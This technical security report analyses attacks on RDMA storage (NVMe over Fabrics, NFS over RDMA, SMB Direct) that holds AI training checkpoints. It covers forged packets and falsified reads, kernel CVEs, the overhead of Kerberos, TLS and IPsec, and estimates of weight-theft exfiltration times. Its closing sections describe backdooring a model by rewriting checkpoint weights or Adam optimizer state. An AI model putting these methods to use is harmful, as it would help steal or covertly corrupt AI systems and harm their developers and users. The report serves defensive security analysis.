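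They also injected packets through an IPsec link between two Mellanox cards, working as an ordinary user on one of the machines. IPsec protects all queue pairs between the two machines alike, so it let the forged packets through. The tool from *ReDMArk*, an earlier study by Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, failed the same test. It needed administrator rights and built its packets outside the RDMA hardware, so IPsec could detect and drop them.

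### Forged writes and forged completions

Taranov and colleagues sent small forged write requests that carried their data inside the message. The Linux and SPDK targets both wrote the forged blocks to disk, regardless of the file permissions on the host.

Each of these requests can carry about 2,000 16-bit weights. Replacing a whole 14 TB checkpoint would take more than three billion requests, but damaging it takes far fewer. The attacker specifies block numbers, not file names, so to change particular weights they must first work out where the file system stored them.

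If the attacker injects a single packet, the host's next genuine packet has the same sequence number, and the server's RNIC discards it as a duplicate. A host running SPDK then mistakes the reply to the forged request for the reply to its own. If its own request was a write, the host would presumably treat part of the checkpoint as saved even though the target never received it. A Linux host ignores the early reply, never gets another, and disconnects. In both cases the forged data is on the disk, but with Linux an administrator could notice the disconnection.

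An attacker can also forge the target's reply to a large write, reporting completion before the target has finished fetching the data. An SPDK host may then reuse the buffer, so the target saves corrupted data. A Linux host withdraws the memory key early, which probably makes the transfer fail instead. Taranov and colleagues tested this attack as a same-node user by running their tool on the storage server.

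### Falsified reads, and why Linux resisted better than SPDK

During a read, the attacker can fill the host's open buffer with a forged RDMA write before the target does. The host's RNIC then discards the target's genuine write because it has already received that sequence number. The target's reply arrives as usual, and the host uses the attacker's data. A training run could restart from false weights while the checkpoint on the disk stayed intact, so checking the stored file afterward would not reveal the attack.

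For this attack, the attacker needs the buffer's address and a valid memory key. SPDK made both predictable by placing its memory at a fixed address by default and registering it once, with a single key for all of it. Rothenberger and colleagues had found that RNICs often generated weak memory keys. Some gave the first registration after a reboot the same key every time.

The Linux driver registers memory separately for each request, wherever the application put its buffers, and withdraws the key afterward. It can do this because the kernel has a fast registration method. SPDK runs outside the kernel, where registering memory is slower, so it kept its registrations for speed.

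To attack a Linux host, Taranov and colleagues had to assume that the host had only one request in progress at a time and that the attacker had eavesdropped on the latest sequence number and memory key, even though their own threat model excludes eavesdropping. They consider the attack possible under more realistic conditions, but harder. Linux's keys were sequential and therefore predictable, so this protection comes from how quickly they expire.

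The SPDK target also opened its own memory to remote access, which was unnecessary because only targets issue one-sided transfers. This exposed it to forged RDMA writes from another user on the same GPU node. The Linux target did not allow remote access to its memory.

These experiments demonstrate alteration and interruption. None of them copied a checkpoint to the attacker.

### Slowing or cutting the connection

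When an RDMA network is congested, the receiving RNIC sends notifications that make the sender slow down. These notifications contain no proof of origin and no sequence number, so an attacker needs only the queue pair number to forge them. In a benchmark, forged notifications cut a connection from 2,713 MB/s to 0.04 MB/s. At that speed, a 1 MB piece of a checkpoint takes 25 seconds to transfer. Notifications aimed at a different connection on the same card didn't slow the first one, so packet volume alone wasn't the cause. The attack works only on RoCE and requires administrator rights.

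An attacker can also cut the connection. The RDMA connection manager, the software that opens and closes RDMA connections, accepts a disconnect request from any sender who supplies the queue pair number and two 32-bit keys, one from each end. The manager sends those keys unencrypted when it sets up the connection, and consecutive keys often differ by a single bit.

In their main test of this attack, Taranov and colleagues captured the keys from the network, which again breaks the rule against eavesdropping. They also built a tool that finds the keys on a machine where the attacker has an account. Searching the roughly 2^35 combinations takes 57 minutes at the 10 million requests per second they measured. But the other end of a storage connection is on the server, and the attacker would still have to guess the key for that end. Without eavesdropping, the attack is less certain than the plain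 "yes" in their table implies.

A forged disconnect request only notifies the software, but both SPDK and Linux acted on the notice and closed the connection. An attacker who knows the sequence number can also break the connection by injecting an invalid packet.

Hosts reconnect automatically, but an ordinary user can prevent this by opening every queue pair the machine allows. The limit applies to the whole machine, not to each user, so even the kernel's storage driver can't open another.

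### The seven attacks against each protection

The table gives the results from Taranov and colleagues. "Login" means in-band authentication with DH-HMAC-CHAP, and "yes" means the attack remains feasible.

| Attack | Effect | Same-node user: no protection | Same-node user: login | Same-node user: IPsec | Hostile host: no protection | Hostile host: login | Hostile host: IPsec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
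| Forge a request | Target executes a false request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forge a reply | Host ends a request early | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Corrupt memory | Machine uses false data | Yes, harder on Linux | Yes, harder on Linux | Yes, harder on Linux | Yes, harder on Linux | Yes, harder on Linux | No |
| Use up queue pairs | New connections fail | Yes, unless limited per user | Yes, unless limited per user | Yes, unless limited per user | No | No | No |
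| Forge congestion notices | Connection slows down | No | No | No | Yes, RoCE only | Yes, RoCE only | No |
| Forge a disconnect request | Connection closes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inject an invalid packet | Connection closes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The login blocks no attack that would otherwise work, because it adds nothing to later packets. Taranov and colleagues believed it was available only over TCP, so they probably filled in those columns by reasoning rather than by experiment, but the reasoning holds either way.

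IPsec stops five of the six attacks open to a hostile host, but none of the six open to a same-node user. A hostile host can still forge a disconnect request, because the connection manager accepts one from any machine that can reach it. On a training cluster, each GPU node would normally have its own valid IPsec link to the storage server, so an attacker on any of them could deliver the request. On native InfiniBand, where IPsec isn't available, the "no protection" columns apply.

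### How far the 2022 results still apply

The table comes from a February 2022 preprint. The study appeared that November at ACM CCS, a major security conference, and received an honorable mention for best paper. The published abstract reports the same number of attacks on the same two implementations. The published version also cites the connection manager's key generator in Linux 5.18.5, which suggests that the generator still mattered in mid-2022.

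Taranov and colleagues notified Mellanox, Broadcom, Intel and the NVMe working group before they submitted the study. SPDK was then at version 21.07, and the newest card they tested is much older than current training clusters, so their results don't show whether a system bought in 2026 has the same weaknesses. An operator should ask the card's vendor whether queue pair numbers and memory keys are random, and whether the firmware refuses a second local queue pair with the same destination. An operator using an SPDK target should also find out whether it still opens its memory to remote writes.

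One weakness is in the packet format. Taranov and colleagues suggest adding the source queue pair number to every packet, which would add four bytes to each and require a revision of the InfiniBand architecture. Firmware that refused duplicate destinations would be simpler, but it could slow down new connections and let an attacker discover which remote queue pairs are in use.

A different remedy is to authenticate every NVMe message. Taranov and colleagues propose a keyed checksum on each request and reply, and another on any data transferred separately. The receiver has to block network access to its memory before checking the data, or an attacker could change the data after the check. SMB's RDMA transforms follow a similar design.

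Operators can also take the storage connection out of users' reach. NVIDIA's BlueField cards can present remote storage to a node as a local disk. The node's operating system then doesn't share an RDMA driver with the card, which prevents the same-node attacks. Chrapek and colleagues built their secured version of NVMe over Fabrics on one of these cards.

Linux already had a defense, the RDMA controller, against the attack that uses up queue pairs. It limits how many RDMA resources a group of processes can use. Taranov and colleagues learned of it from RDMA vendors and say few administrators knew it existed.

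More recent work suggests that sharing a card safely is still difficult. In *Noisy Neighbor* (2025), an attacker takes another tenant's bandwidth by opening more queue pairs. *MTRDMA* (2026) proposes a quota for each tenant, but notes that a training job with N processes can open N(N-1) queue pairs in one burst at startup, or 4,032 for 64 processes. A process that replaces a failed one must also reconnect before the job can continue, so a quota that is too low could block a restart even without an attacker. Some limits may also have no effect, as on the platform used for the *MTRDMA* tests, where the firmware ignored queue depth limits below 4,096.

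### Whether NFS over RDMA and SMB Direct share the problem

Taranov and colleagues say their attacks apply to any system that uses RDMA, but the only storage protocol they tested was NVMe over Fabrics. The following table is therefore inferred from how NFS over RDMA and SMB Direct work.

| Attack | NFS over RDMA | SMB Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Forge a request or reply | Plausible with AUTH_SYS; Kerberos should reject it | Plausible if the session is neither signed nor encrypted |
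| Falsify the data of a read | Plausible with AUTH_SYS and krb5; krb5i and krb5p should reveal it | Plausible without signing or encryption; RDMA transforms should reveal it |
| Slow down or cut the connection | Plausible with every flavor | Plausible even with encryption |
| Use up queue pairs | Plausible with every flavor | Plausible where ordinary users can create queue pairs |

The attacks on the connection are the most likely to carry over, because they take place below the storage protocol. An attacker would also need a valid memory key to falsify a read. An NFS client that follows the standard's advice on memory keys should resist that attack at least as well as the Linux NVMe driver does.

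SMB encryption, krb5i and krb5p protect each user's messages separately, so another user of the same RNIC can't forge them. IPsec can't protect users' messages separately, so a site that chooses krb5 with IPsec to keep direct data placement would be more exposed to falsified reads if an ordinary user had an account on the storage server.

The tests covered InfiniBand and RoCE, not iWARP, and the tools used the standard RDMA library for Linux. An ordinary Windows user may not be able to create queue pairs in the same way, but that wouldn't stop a hostile Linux host from sending forged packets to a Windows server.

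### Memory errors in the Linux RDMA target

Exploiting a bug in the storage server can be easier than forging packets, because the attacker can open their own connection instead of relying on one that someone else opened.

Wise (June 2018) proposed in *nvme-rdma* that NVMe requests be allowed to carry up to 16 KB of data inside the message. This makes small writes faster because the target doesn't have to fetch the data separately. The request includes the data's length and an offset for where it begins. The target adds the two and checks that the total is within the limit.

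On May 28, 2026, Bryam Vargas, an independent researcher who writes as hexlabsecurity, reported in *nvmet-rdma* (2026) that this addition could overflow. A computer stores the total in a fixed number of digits, so a total that is too large loses its leading digits. With only two decimal digits, for example, 98 plus 5 is stored as 03. A very large offset can therefore produce a small total that passes the check.

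The target then uses memory outside the buffer. In one test, a single write request made the target copy about 4 KB of kernel memory to the disk, where the attacker could read it back. Kernel memory on a storage server could include parts of other hosts' checkpoints or their login secrets, though Vargas mentions only kernel program code. Another request crashed the target, and the attacker could crash it again after every reconnection. Vargas saw no way for an attacker to run their own code through the bug.

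The attacker has to complete a Connect command before sending the write. If the target admits any host, any machine that can reach it over RDMA can trigger the bug. If the target uses an allow list without a login, the attacker only needs to give an NQN on the list. If the target requires DH-HMAC-CHAP, the attacker needs a valid key, but an administrator of any GPU node that uses the storage already has one.

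### CVE-2026-72129

CVE-2026-72129 is a related error in the same code. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-72129*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database with text from kernel.org, it affects targets configured to accept more than one memory page of data inside a message. A page is 4 KB on most servers. If the offset is past the first page, the target miscalculates the amount of data remaining there as about 4 GB and reads far beyond the buffer.

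The overflow that Vargas reported works at the default limit, but NVD's entry doesn't mention it, so an operator who uses that limit might wrongly conclude from the entry that the target is safe. An earlier version of the patch, which the automated kernel tester syzbot processed, describes the bounds check as unsound whenever the offset isn't zero. Operators should confirm that their kernel includes fixes for both the overflow and the miscalculation.

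The fix for CVE-2026-72129 makes the target find the correct page and count the pages from there. Radix Linux (2026), which mirrors the kernel's change log, lists it among the changes merged in June for Linux 7.2. Kernel maintainers also added it to the stable 6.12 series. The CVE record followed on August 15. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72129 kernel* (2026) links to updates issued from September 8 onward, more than three months after Vargas posted the details on a public mailing list. A storage server that gets its kernel from a Linux distribution could have been exposed that whole time.

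Sources disagree about the severity. *CVE-2026-72129* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, scores the flaw 9.8 out of 10, while Red Hat rates it "high". NVD's entry had no score when it was first published. Vargas estimated scores for the overflow of 7.5 for the memory leak and 8.2 for the crash, or 6.5 and 7.1 if the target restricts which hosts can connect.

The security site Lutra Security also gives 9.8, arguing that the target can free memory it is still using, which might let an attacker take control of the server. This seems to misread the kernel's description, which says that the new code would have wrongly freed memory without an extra check. The score also applies only if the attacker needs no privileges, which isn't true of a target that requires a login.

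A score of 9.8 is therefore probably too high for most configurations. The update is still urgent for a target that admits any host, because one unauthenticated machine could crash the storage that a whole cluster saves to.

### Other flaws in storage servers

There is much less evidence for a flaw in SPDK. GitLab's *SPDK is vulnerable to buffer overflow in the NVMe-oF target component* reports one in version 25.05 in a single sentence. It doesn't explain how an attacker would trigger the overflow, whether they would need to log in, or which version fixes it. Anyone still running 25.05 should ask the SPDK project or their storage vendor for these details.

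Moving to TCP doesn't avoid this kind of error. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23112 kernel* (2026) describes missing bounds checks in the Linux NVMe/TCP target. Without them, a message with a bad length or offset could make the target run past the end of a list. Red Hat rates the flaw "medium".

The login adds code that an attacker can reach before authenticating. In the 2023 talk *NVMe New Vulnerabilities Made Easy*, Lossos demonstrated a remote denial of service that needed no authentication. The June 2026 changes listed by Radix Linux also make the Linux target reject buffers that are too short in Authentication Receive, one of the two commands that carry the login.

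Secure channels have an advantage here because they start earlier. If a TCP target requires TLS, a machine without a valid key can't complete the handshake, so it can't reach the NVMe code to send a Connect command or a malformed write. A strict IPsec policy does the same for RoCEv2. However, the TLS or IPsec software can have bugs of its own, and neither protocol protects the target from an attacker who controls a GPU node with valid keys.

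NFS and SMB servers also process lengths and offsets that clients supply, often inside the kernel, so they can have the same kind of bug. An older example is Red Hat's *CVE-2022-0812 kernel* (2022), which describes NFS over RDMA leaking random memory. Red Hat rated it "medium" but closed its entry as "not a bug", so it is weak evidence of a practical risk. Operators of NFS over RDMA or SMB Direct should check current advisories for their exact server and kernel versions, because a clean result for the NVMe target does not rule out bugs in the file server.

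## How often protection is switched off, and what it costs

Nobody seems to have published a survey of how often operators turn on authentication or encryption for RDMA storage in training clusters. Indirect evidence from software defaults, vendors' advice and a few published configurations suggests that protection is often off, but is not enough to estimate a percentage. The evidence on performance overhead is better, although most measurements come from ordinary TCP networks.

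### What people have counted

The closest thing to a measurement of how often protection is switched off is a 2016 scan by the security company Fortinet, which looked for NFS servers with Shodan, a search engine for machines on the internet. According to Loeb (2016), 10% of them were open to anyone without a password, often for writing as well as reading. Softpedia's *Over 18,000 exposed NFS servers found in the US alone* (2016) reports on the same scan. Shodan finds only servers that are reachable from the internet, which a training cluster's storage normally isn't, so the figure doesn't show how many clusters use Kerberos.

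By contrast, one poster on the Linux NFS mailing list said in 2023 that almost all of their site's NFS activity used krb5 (*Re: question about the performance impact of sec=krb5*).

A storage vendor that collects configuration data from its customers could publish how many of them use each NFS security flavor or require an NVMe login. *SoK* (2016), a review of protocol design and deployment, cites similar data from Cisco on how 1,724,827 devices were configured for SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment.

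### Defaults and vendor advice

Defaults are the weakest indirect evidence, because an operator with valuable weights may well change them. The Linux and SPDK targets for NVMe don't require a login until someone configures a key. Encryption is less mature. Red Hat's *Configuring an NVMe/TCP host using TLS with Pre-Shared-Keys* labels TLS for NVMe a Technology Preview, which Red Hat doesn't recommend for production. An administrator also has to request it when connecting. Oracle confirms that Linux's TLS for NVMe doesn't work over RDMA.

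Vendors' advice is somewhat stronger evidence, because administrators see it while deciding what to turn on. Microsoft gives the most explicit advice. In events 30909 and 30910, it suggests turning off signing or encryption to speed up SMB Direct, but warns that this is less secure and that administrators should consider it only on "trustworthy private networks with strict access control".

In the article that explains these events, Microsoft recommends against signing and encryption where network performance is important. The article also says the slowdown may begin after an administrator applies Microsoft's own security baseline for Windows Server 2016, which turns signing on. Dell Technologies repeats the warning about signing for Storage Spaces Direct, a Windows feature that pools the disks of several servers, and cites the same article.

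In *Choosing Your AI Storage Protocol*, Platonov (2025), who works for the storage vendor Xinnor, gives similar advice to people who build NFS storage for AI. Platonov favors AUTH_SYS because it leaves the processor free, and recommends krb5i and krb5p only where required because they "can cost tens of % of BW" (bandwidth). The talk includes no measurements of any Kerberos flavor.

### Published configurations and MLPerf Storage

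Platonov's talk gives three example NFS mounts for AI workloads, one of them over RDMA, and none specifies a security flavor. Its table of SMB settings for the same workloads doesn't mention signing or encryption. These examples are mainly for small and medium clusters. The NetApp and Everpure designs for larger clusters offer NFS over RDMA, but that doesn't show which security flavor their customers use.

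MLPerf Storage publishes results from many vendors. Each row in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists the submitter, the system name, and the storage protocol and software, but an entry for "NFS" could mean any of the four security flavors.

The benchmark also gives vendors no reason to turn protection on. In version 3.0, according to NVIDIA (2026), the checkpoint test writes ten checkpoints, clears the clients' caches where required and reads the checkpoints back. It reports only write and read bandwidth, so a vendor that encrypted the data would risk a lower score and get no credit for the encryption. StorageReview reports that an Everpure system whose data nodes use RDMA led the categories for 405-billion- and 1.25-trillion-parameter models. A survey could start by checking the files behind the submissions for mount options, but those would show how vendors tune for a benchmark, which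 may differ from how customers run their clusters.

### Login costs and data costs

Authentication happens mostly at the start of a connection, while protecting the data takes processing for every byte. According to NetApp's *Performance*, a guide to NFS over TLS, the handshake takes processor time once per connection, for key exchange and certificates. After that, each record has to be encrypted and decrypted.

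An NVMe login takes time only when a client connects, so it shouldn't slow a checkpoint save. It can slow reconnection, and NetApp warns of "mount storms", in which many clients reconnect at once after a failover.

Krb5, whose checksum leaves out the file data, also adds little overhead. In a test in Red Hat's *Performance issues on the NFS client*, the client wrote a file of about 50 GB in 1 MB blocks at 871 MB/s with AUTH_SYS and 869 MB/s with krb5, so proving the user's identity did not measurably slow the writes. Platonov's warning is about krb5i and krb5p, so it is a poor reason to choose AUTH_SYS over krb5.

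### Checking and encrypting NFS data

In the same Red Hat test, krb5i reached 409 MB/s and krb5p 349 MB/s. With NFS 4.2 instead of 4.1, krb5p fell to 262 MB/s. The client ran Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 and the server was a NetApp AFF A250. Red Hat doesn't give the link speed, but AUTH_SYS reached 1.1 GB/s, close to the hardware's limit, which suggests a 10 Gb/s network.

Microsoft's *Performance impact of Kerberos on Azure NetApp Files NFSv4.1 volumes* reports average throughput losses of 53% for krb5, 55% for krb5i and 77% for krb5p, with one client and one volume. The krb5i and krb5p figures roughly match Red Hat's, but the krb5 figure doesn't, and it's hard to see why a header checksum would halve throughput. Wang (2023) asked about these numbers in *question about the performance impact of sec=krb5*, and Lever, who edited the NFS over RDMA standard, replied that they "don't seem quite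 right". At the time, Microsoft's page listed an added delay of 3.2 ms for krb5, twice that for krb5p. It now lists 0.2 ms, but the 53% hasn't changed. Microsoft also tested small random requests and metadata-heavy work, so Red Hat's test is closer to a checkpoint save.

Kerberos can also be slow when Linux's nconnect option spreads one mount over several connections. In Red Hat's article, going from one connection to four raised AUTH_SYS throughput to 1.1 GB/s but cut krb5 from 869 to 323 MB/s. Microsoft explains that all the connections share one Kerberos session, which accepts only messages whose sequence numbers fall within a moving window. With several connections, messages often arrive outside the window, so the session has to be set up again and the client has to resend its messages.

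Platonov recommends starting with eight connections for TCP or four for RDMA. An operator who tunes a mount this way and later turns on krb5 could lose more than two thirds of its speed and blame authentication, when the cause is using krb5 with multiple connections. Microsoft advises against this combination.

Krb5p may also slow restarts more than saves. NetApp's *High latency or reduced throughput seen when using NFS4.1 with krb5p security* reports that krb5p slows reads more than writes and that most of the delay comes from the storage server's processor.

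None of these tests appears to have used RDMA. Over RDMA, krb5i and krb5p also prevent direct data placement, so the percentage loss could be larger on a fast network. Lever and colleagues say only that the two flavors require "significant computation and movement of data" at both ends.

### TLS, and the cost of leaving RDMA

Using TLS means moving the storage traffic to TCP, which reduces throughput and raises processor load even before encryption. Platonov measured this with an MLPerf checkpoint test for a 405-billion-parameter model, using one client and one server with 48 processor cores. Over RDMA and one network port, the client wrote at 15.7 GB/s and read at 16.1 GB/s, with an average processor load of 33%. The best TCP result on one port, using 16 connections, was 13.7 GB/s for writes and 9.6 GB/s for reads, at 60% load. With four connections, TCP reached only 6.2 GB/s for writes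 and 3.1 GB/s for reads, so a badly tuned TCP mount can reduce throughput more than encryption would.

*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) reports a similar gap with no storage involved. On a 40 Gb/s card, RDMA writes reached 37.2 Gb/s and TCP reached 21.6 Gb/s.

TLS slows transfers further. NetApp found NFS over TLS to be within about 10% of the speed of unencrypted NFS when the network card did the encryption, and about 30% slower in the worst case when software did it. NetApp doesn't guarantee these figures. Combining a 10% slowdown with Platonov's one-port results gives a rough estimate that writes would be about 21% slower and reads about 46% slower than over RDMA. The estimate is rough because the two tests used different hardware.

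*Autonomous NIC Offloads* (Pismenny, Eran and colleagues, 2021) reports that encryption and integrity checks took more than half of the processor time for each TLS record in tests at 100 Gb/s. When the network card took over this work, one core could send 3.3 times as much data and receive 2.2 times as much.

The benefit depends on request size. In a test that served files from a remote NVMe drive, moving TLS to the card made a 256 KB request 20% faster but a 4 KB request only 1% faster. This probably explains why *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024) found no clear advantage from hardware TLS for 4 KB NVMe reads. Checkpoint requests are large, so they should benefit.

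Encryption can also make a connection unreliable. *NVMe-TCP performance improvements* (Reinecke, 2025) describes a partner whose storage began to time out under TLS as the number of NVMe controllers grew. Eventually even the first Connect command timed out, and the system was unusable. Reinecke traced the problem and wrote a patch in March 2025. An operator should therefore test NVMe over TLS with a realistic number of connections, because a fast result on one host doesn't rule out these timeouts.

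### Encrypting RDMA traffic

Lever and colleagues expect a small loss from IPsec on RDMA storage but don't quantify it, and nobody else seems to have published a measurement on storage traffic.

*RoCE BALBOA* (2025) describes an RDMA network card that encrypts data as it passes through. For comparison, the paper reports encrypting gigabyte-sized RDMA buffers on an AMD server processor at about 3.6 GB/s, roughly a seventh of the capacity of a 200 Gb/s link. Part of the shortfall came from the way the software waited for data, so the figure understates what a processor can do.

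*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* instead encrypts data in a network switch and reports that this is much faster than encrypting it on the computer. But the computer ran the encryption in a Python script, which is a weak baseline. Encrypting at the switch also leaves the cable between the GPU node and the switch unprotected.

For SMB Direct, a 2021 chart by Tran and Xin compares the old fallback with the RDMA transforms for encrypted, signed and unprotected reads and writes on a 50 Gb/s network with a four-core processor. The bars have no printed values, and Microsoft says in its article only that encryption on Server 2022 causes "relatively minor performance degradation". According to Microsoft, signing was faster than encryption for ordinary use in SMB 3.0, but encryption is faster in SMB 3.1. Choosing signing alone to save time is therefore out of date, unless signing proves faster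 on a particular pair of machines.

The measurements with usable numbers compare as follows:

| Change | Test | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| AUTH_SYS to krb5 | Red Hat, 1 MB writes, one connection | None measurable |
| AUTH_SYS to krb5 | Red Hat, 1 MB writes, four connections | 71% |
| AUTH_SYS to krb5i | Red Hat, 1 MB writes, one connection | 53% |
| AUTH_SYS to krb5p | Red Hat, 1 MB writes, one connection | 60% to 70% |
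| AUTH_SYS to krb5, krb5i or krb5p | Microsoft, mixed workloads in Azure | 53%, 55% or 77% |
| NFS over RDMA to NFS over TCP, both unencrypted | Platonov, checkpoints, one port | 13% for writes, 40% for reads |
| Unencrypted NFS to TLS in the network card | NetApp, a range of workloads | About 10% |
| Unencrypted NFS to TLS in software | NetApp, worst case | About 30% |

### What the cost means for a training run

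Suppose a run saves a 14 TB checkpoint every 30 minutes at 1 TB/s, and training stops during the write. The write takes 14 seconds out of every 1,800, or 0.8% of the time. If protection halves the bandwidth, the write takes 28 seconds, or 1.6%. On a cluster of 16,000 accelerators, the extra 14 seconds is like leaving about 125 of them idle.

A speed of 1 TB/s is near the top of the published results. Argonne National Laboratory reported almost that much on Aurora, which saved a checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model in under 10 seconds. The production runs that VAST Data described were much slower, at 50–200 GB/s, and at those speeds protection costs far more if training has to wait:

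| Unprotected write speed | No protection | 10% slower | Half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB/s | 14 s (0.8%) | 16 s (0.9%) | 28 s (1.6%) |
| 200 GB/s | 70 s (3.9%) | 78 s (4.3%) | 140 s (7.8%) |
| 50 GB/s | 280 s (15.6%) | 311 s (17.3%) | 560 s (31.1%) |

Asynchronous saving removes most of this delay. Each node copies its share of the checkpoint into ordinary memory, training resumes, and the node writes the copy to storage in the background. The write only has to finish before the next save, so saving 14 TB every 30 minutes requires an average of 7.8 GB/s. Even the slowest case in the table, 50 GB/s cut in half, is more than three times that rate.

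If the processor does the encryption, it still has less time for other work, such as preparing training data. A slower write also matters when a machine fails, because the run can't restart from a checkpoint that hasn't finished saving. If checkpoints are 30 minutes apart and protection adds 70 seconds to each write, a failure during those added seconds sends the run back another 30 minutes. That added time makes up 70 of every 1,800 seconds, so the average is 70 extra seconds of repeated work per failure.

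Restarts can't load the checkpoint in the background either, so halving both read and write speed at 200 GB/s would add about 140 seconds per failure. Meta's Llama 3 run had a failure about every three hours, so the added delay would take up about 1.3% of the run. With a 1 TB/s system, it would be about 0.25%.

### Does an isolated network need authentication?

People usually justify leaving protection off by saying that the storage network is private. A private network keeps out an attacker using a laptop elsewhere in the building. It also offers some protection against an on-path attacker if the operator controls the switches and nobody else can connect equipment to them.

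It is much weaker against the GPU nodes, which all sit on the storage network and run users' code. Suppose a cluster has 2,000 of them, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that an attacker gains administrator rights. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one node falls is

1 − 0.999^2000 = 86%.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is made up, but a network with thousands of members can safely skip authentication only if each member is extremely secure. Real nodes also tend to run the same software, so one flaw could expose all of them.

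Microsoft's advice has a second condition, that the private network must have "strict access control". Allow lists and AUTH_SYS fit that description poorly because both accept whatever identity a node's administrator claims. A site that skips the login because its network is private has therefore removed part of the access control that was supposed to make the network trustworthy.

Network isolation is a better reason to skip encryption than to skip authentication. Encryption mainly protects against someone who can listen on the network, and it accounts for most of the measured overhead. An NVMe login or krb5 adds very little overhead and stops a compromised node from connecting as another machine or user. Neither stops forged packets, so a site concerned about those still needs IPsec or TLS.

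The argument holds for some clusters, such as one owned by a single small team. It is also stronger if a separate card, such as BlueField, controls which storage each node can reach and the node's administrator can't override it.

Both cases depend on the network staying closed. Fortinet's scan found email backups and server logs on NFS servers open to the internet, which their owners presumably didn't intend.

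## What an attacker can do to a checkpoint, and what encrypting and signing it prevents

Someone with access to a checkpoint can copy it, alter it, replace it with an older one, delete it, or keep the training job from reaching it. Logins and secure channels limit who gets access over the network, but they don't stop a dishonest administrator of the storage servers, where the data may be unprotected on disk. Encrypting and signing the checkpoint itself also protects against such an administrator, although it can't prevent deletion.

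### Which attacker gets which access

The table lists the weakest positions from which an attacker can carry out each attack, and includes the on-path attacker wherever one would succeed. The entries apply to fairly ordinary settings: an NVMe target with an allow list and no login, an NFS server with AUTH_SYS and a list of client addresses, and an SMB share with signing but no encryption.

| | NVMe over Fabrics | NFS over RDMA | SMB Direct |
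|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Reachable host that knows an allowed NQN; on-path attacker | Hostile host with a permitted address; on-path attacker | Reachable host with a user's credentials; on-path attacker |
| Alter, replace with an older copy, or delete | Reachable host that knows an allowed NQN; same-node user on some RNICs; on-path attacker | Hostile host with a permitted address; possibly a same-node user; on-path attacker | Reachable host with a user's credentials |
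| Block access | Same-node user; hostile host; on-path attacker | Same-node user; hostile host; on-path attacker | Same-node user where ordinary users can create queue pairs; hostile host; on-path attacker |

NVMe over Fabrics is the weakest of the three because an attacker needs only a name to get in. With NFS using AUTH_SYS, an attacker normally needs administrator rights on a permitted machine, unless the server accepts requests from unprivileged ports. With SMB, an attacker needs stolen credentials.

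### Stealing the weights

The weights of the one-trillion-parameter example take up 2 TB, which a 400 Gb/s link can carry in 40 seconds at full rate. The storage system would have to supply 50 GB/s to one machine, and not every system can. Platonov's test client read 16.1 GB/s over one port, and at that speed copying the weights takes about two minutes.

The thief now has the weights on a GPU node and still has to get them out of the data center, usually over a slower link:

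| Speed | Full checkpoint (14 TB) | Weights (2 TB) | Weights rounded to 4 bits (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 4.7 minutes | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 10 Gb/s | 3.1 hours | 27 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 31 hours | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mb/s | 13 days | 1.9 days | 11 hours |

The last column is there because a thief may accept a somewhat worse model in return for a quarter of the data.

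Sending a stolen checkpoint out over the internet unnoticed will probably take longer than reading it from storage. On the storage network, the theft looks much like a restart, which also reads a whole checkpoint at high speed. An operator could catch it by comparing large reads with the job schedule, but the read would be over in minutes. GPU nodes have much less reason to send terabytes to the internet, so an operator can cap that traffic or set an alarm on its volume. An attacker can stay below the alarm by sending the data slowly, but then has to remain undetected for days.

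Taranov and colleagues didn't copy any data out in their experiments, so theft by these routes is an inference. The inference is safe for NVMe with an allow list and for NFS with AUTH_SYS, because the attacker only makes ordinary reads under another name.

### File access and block access

On an NFS or SMB share, stealing a checkpoint means copying a directory. The files have names, and these often include the training step.

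An attacker on an NVMe target has to work out which blocks hold the checkpoint. The disk also holds the file system's records, which ordinary software can read. The attacker can copy those first, use them to locate the checkpoint, and fetch only the blocks they need. This gets harder if the operator has spread the files over many disks, or if the real host is writing and changes the records during the copy.

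Block access gives an attacker more freedom to alter data. File permissions don't apply, the file's modification time stays the same, and the target has no file-level log to record the change. If the attacker overwrites a file's data in place, the file system's metadata also stays consistent. Some file systems, such as ZFS, store checksums of file contents and would detect a change unless the attacker also updated the checksums, but many, including ext4, don't store them. The attacker must also avoid blocks that the host is about to rewrite or already has in memory. Of these steps, Taranov and colleagues demonstrated bypassing file permissions.

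### Altered weights and optimizer state

PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has its own format for large checkpoints. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022) explains that each "rank", one of the processes that together train the model, saves its share in at least one file of its own. In PyTorch's source code for version 2.7, an index file called .metadata records the file, offset and length of each piece, so an attacker who can read it can find any tensor. The loader checks that a tensor has the expected shape, but it doesn't check the contents against a keyed hash.

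An attacker with both read and write access could copy the model, train the copy to misbehave on certain inputs, and write the changed weights back. They would usually need to change the 32-bit master weights, because training updates those and derives the 16-bit weights from them. A change to only the 16-bit copy may disappear after a restart.

The optimizer state is a less obvious place to interfere. Adam changes each weight by roughly

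−η × m / √v

where η is the learning rate and m and v are the two running averages from the checkpoint, of recent gradients and of their squares. If an attacker changes m, the next steps push the weight in a direction the attacker chose. With the common setting that keeps 90% of m at each step, the total push is about nine times η × m / √v, using the attacker's value of m. Gradient clipping, which limits unusually large gradients, wouldn't help because it acts on new gradients before they enter the average.

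If the attacker instead makes v a million times larger, the weight moves at a thousandth of its normal speed. The false value then decays over about 270 steps if v keeps 95% of its value at each step, or about 13,800 if it keeps 99.9%. Either change leaves the saved weights untouched, so comparing them with an earlier checkpoint does not reveal the tampering.

These effects follow from the arithmetic of Adam, not from an experiment on a training cluster. Large changes would probably show up in the training loss. A small, targeted change might not show up there, but later training could erase it.

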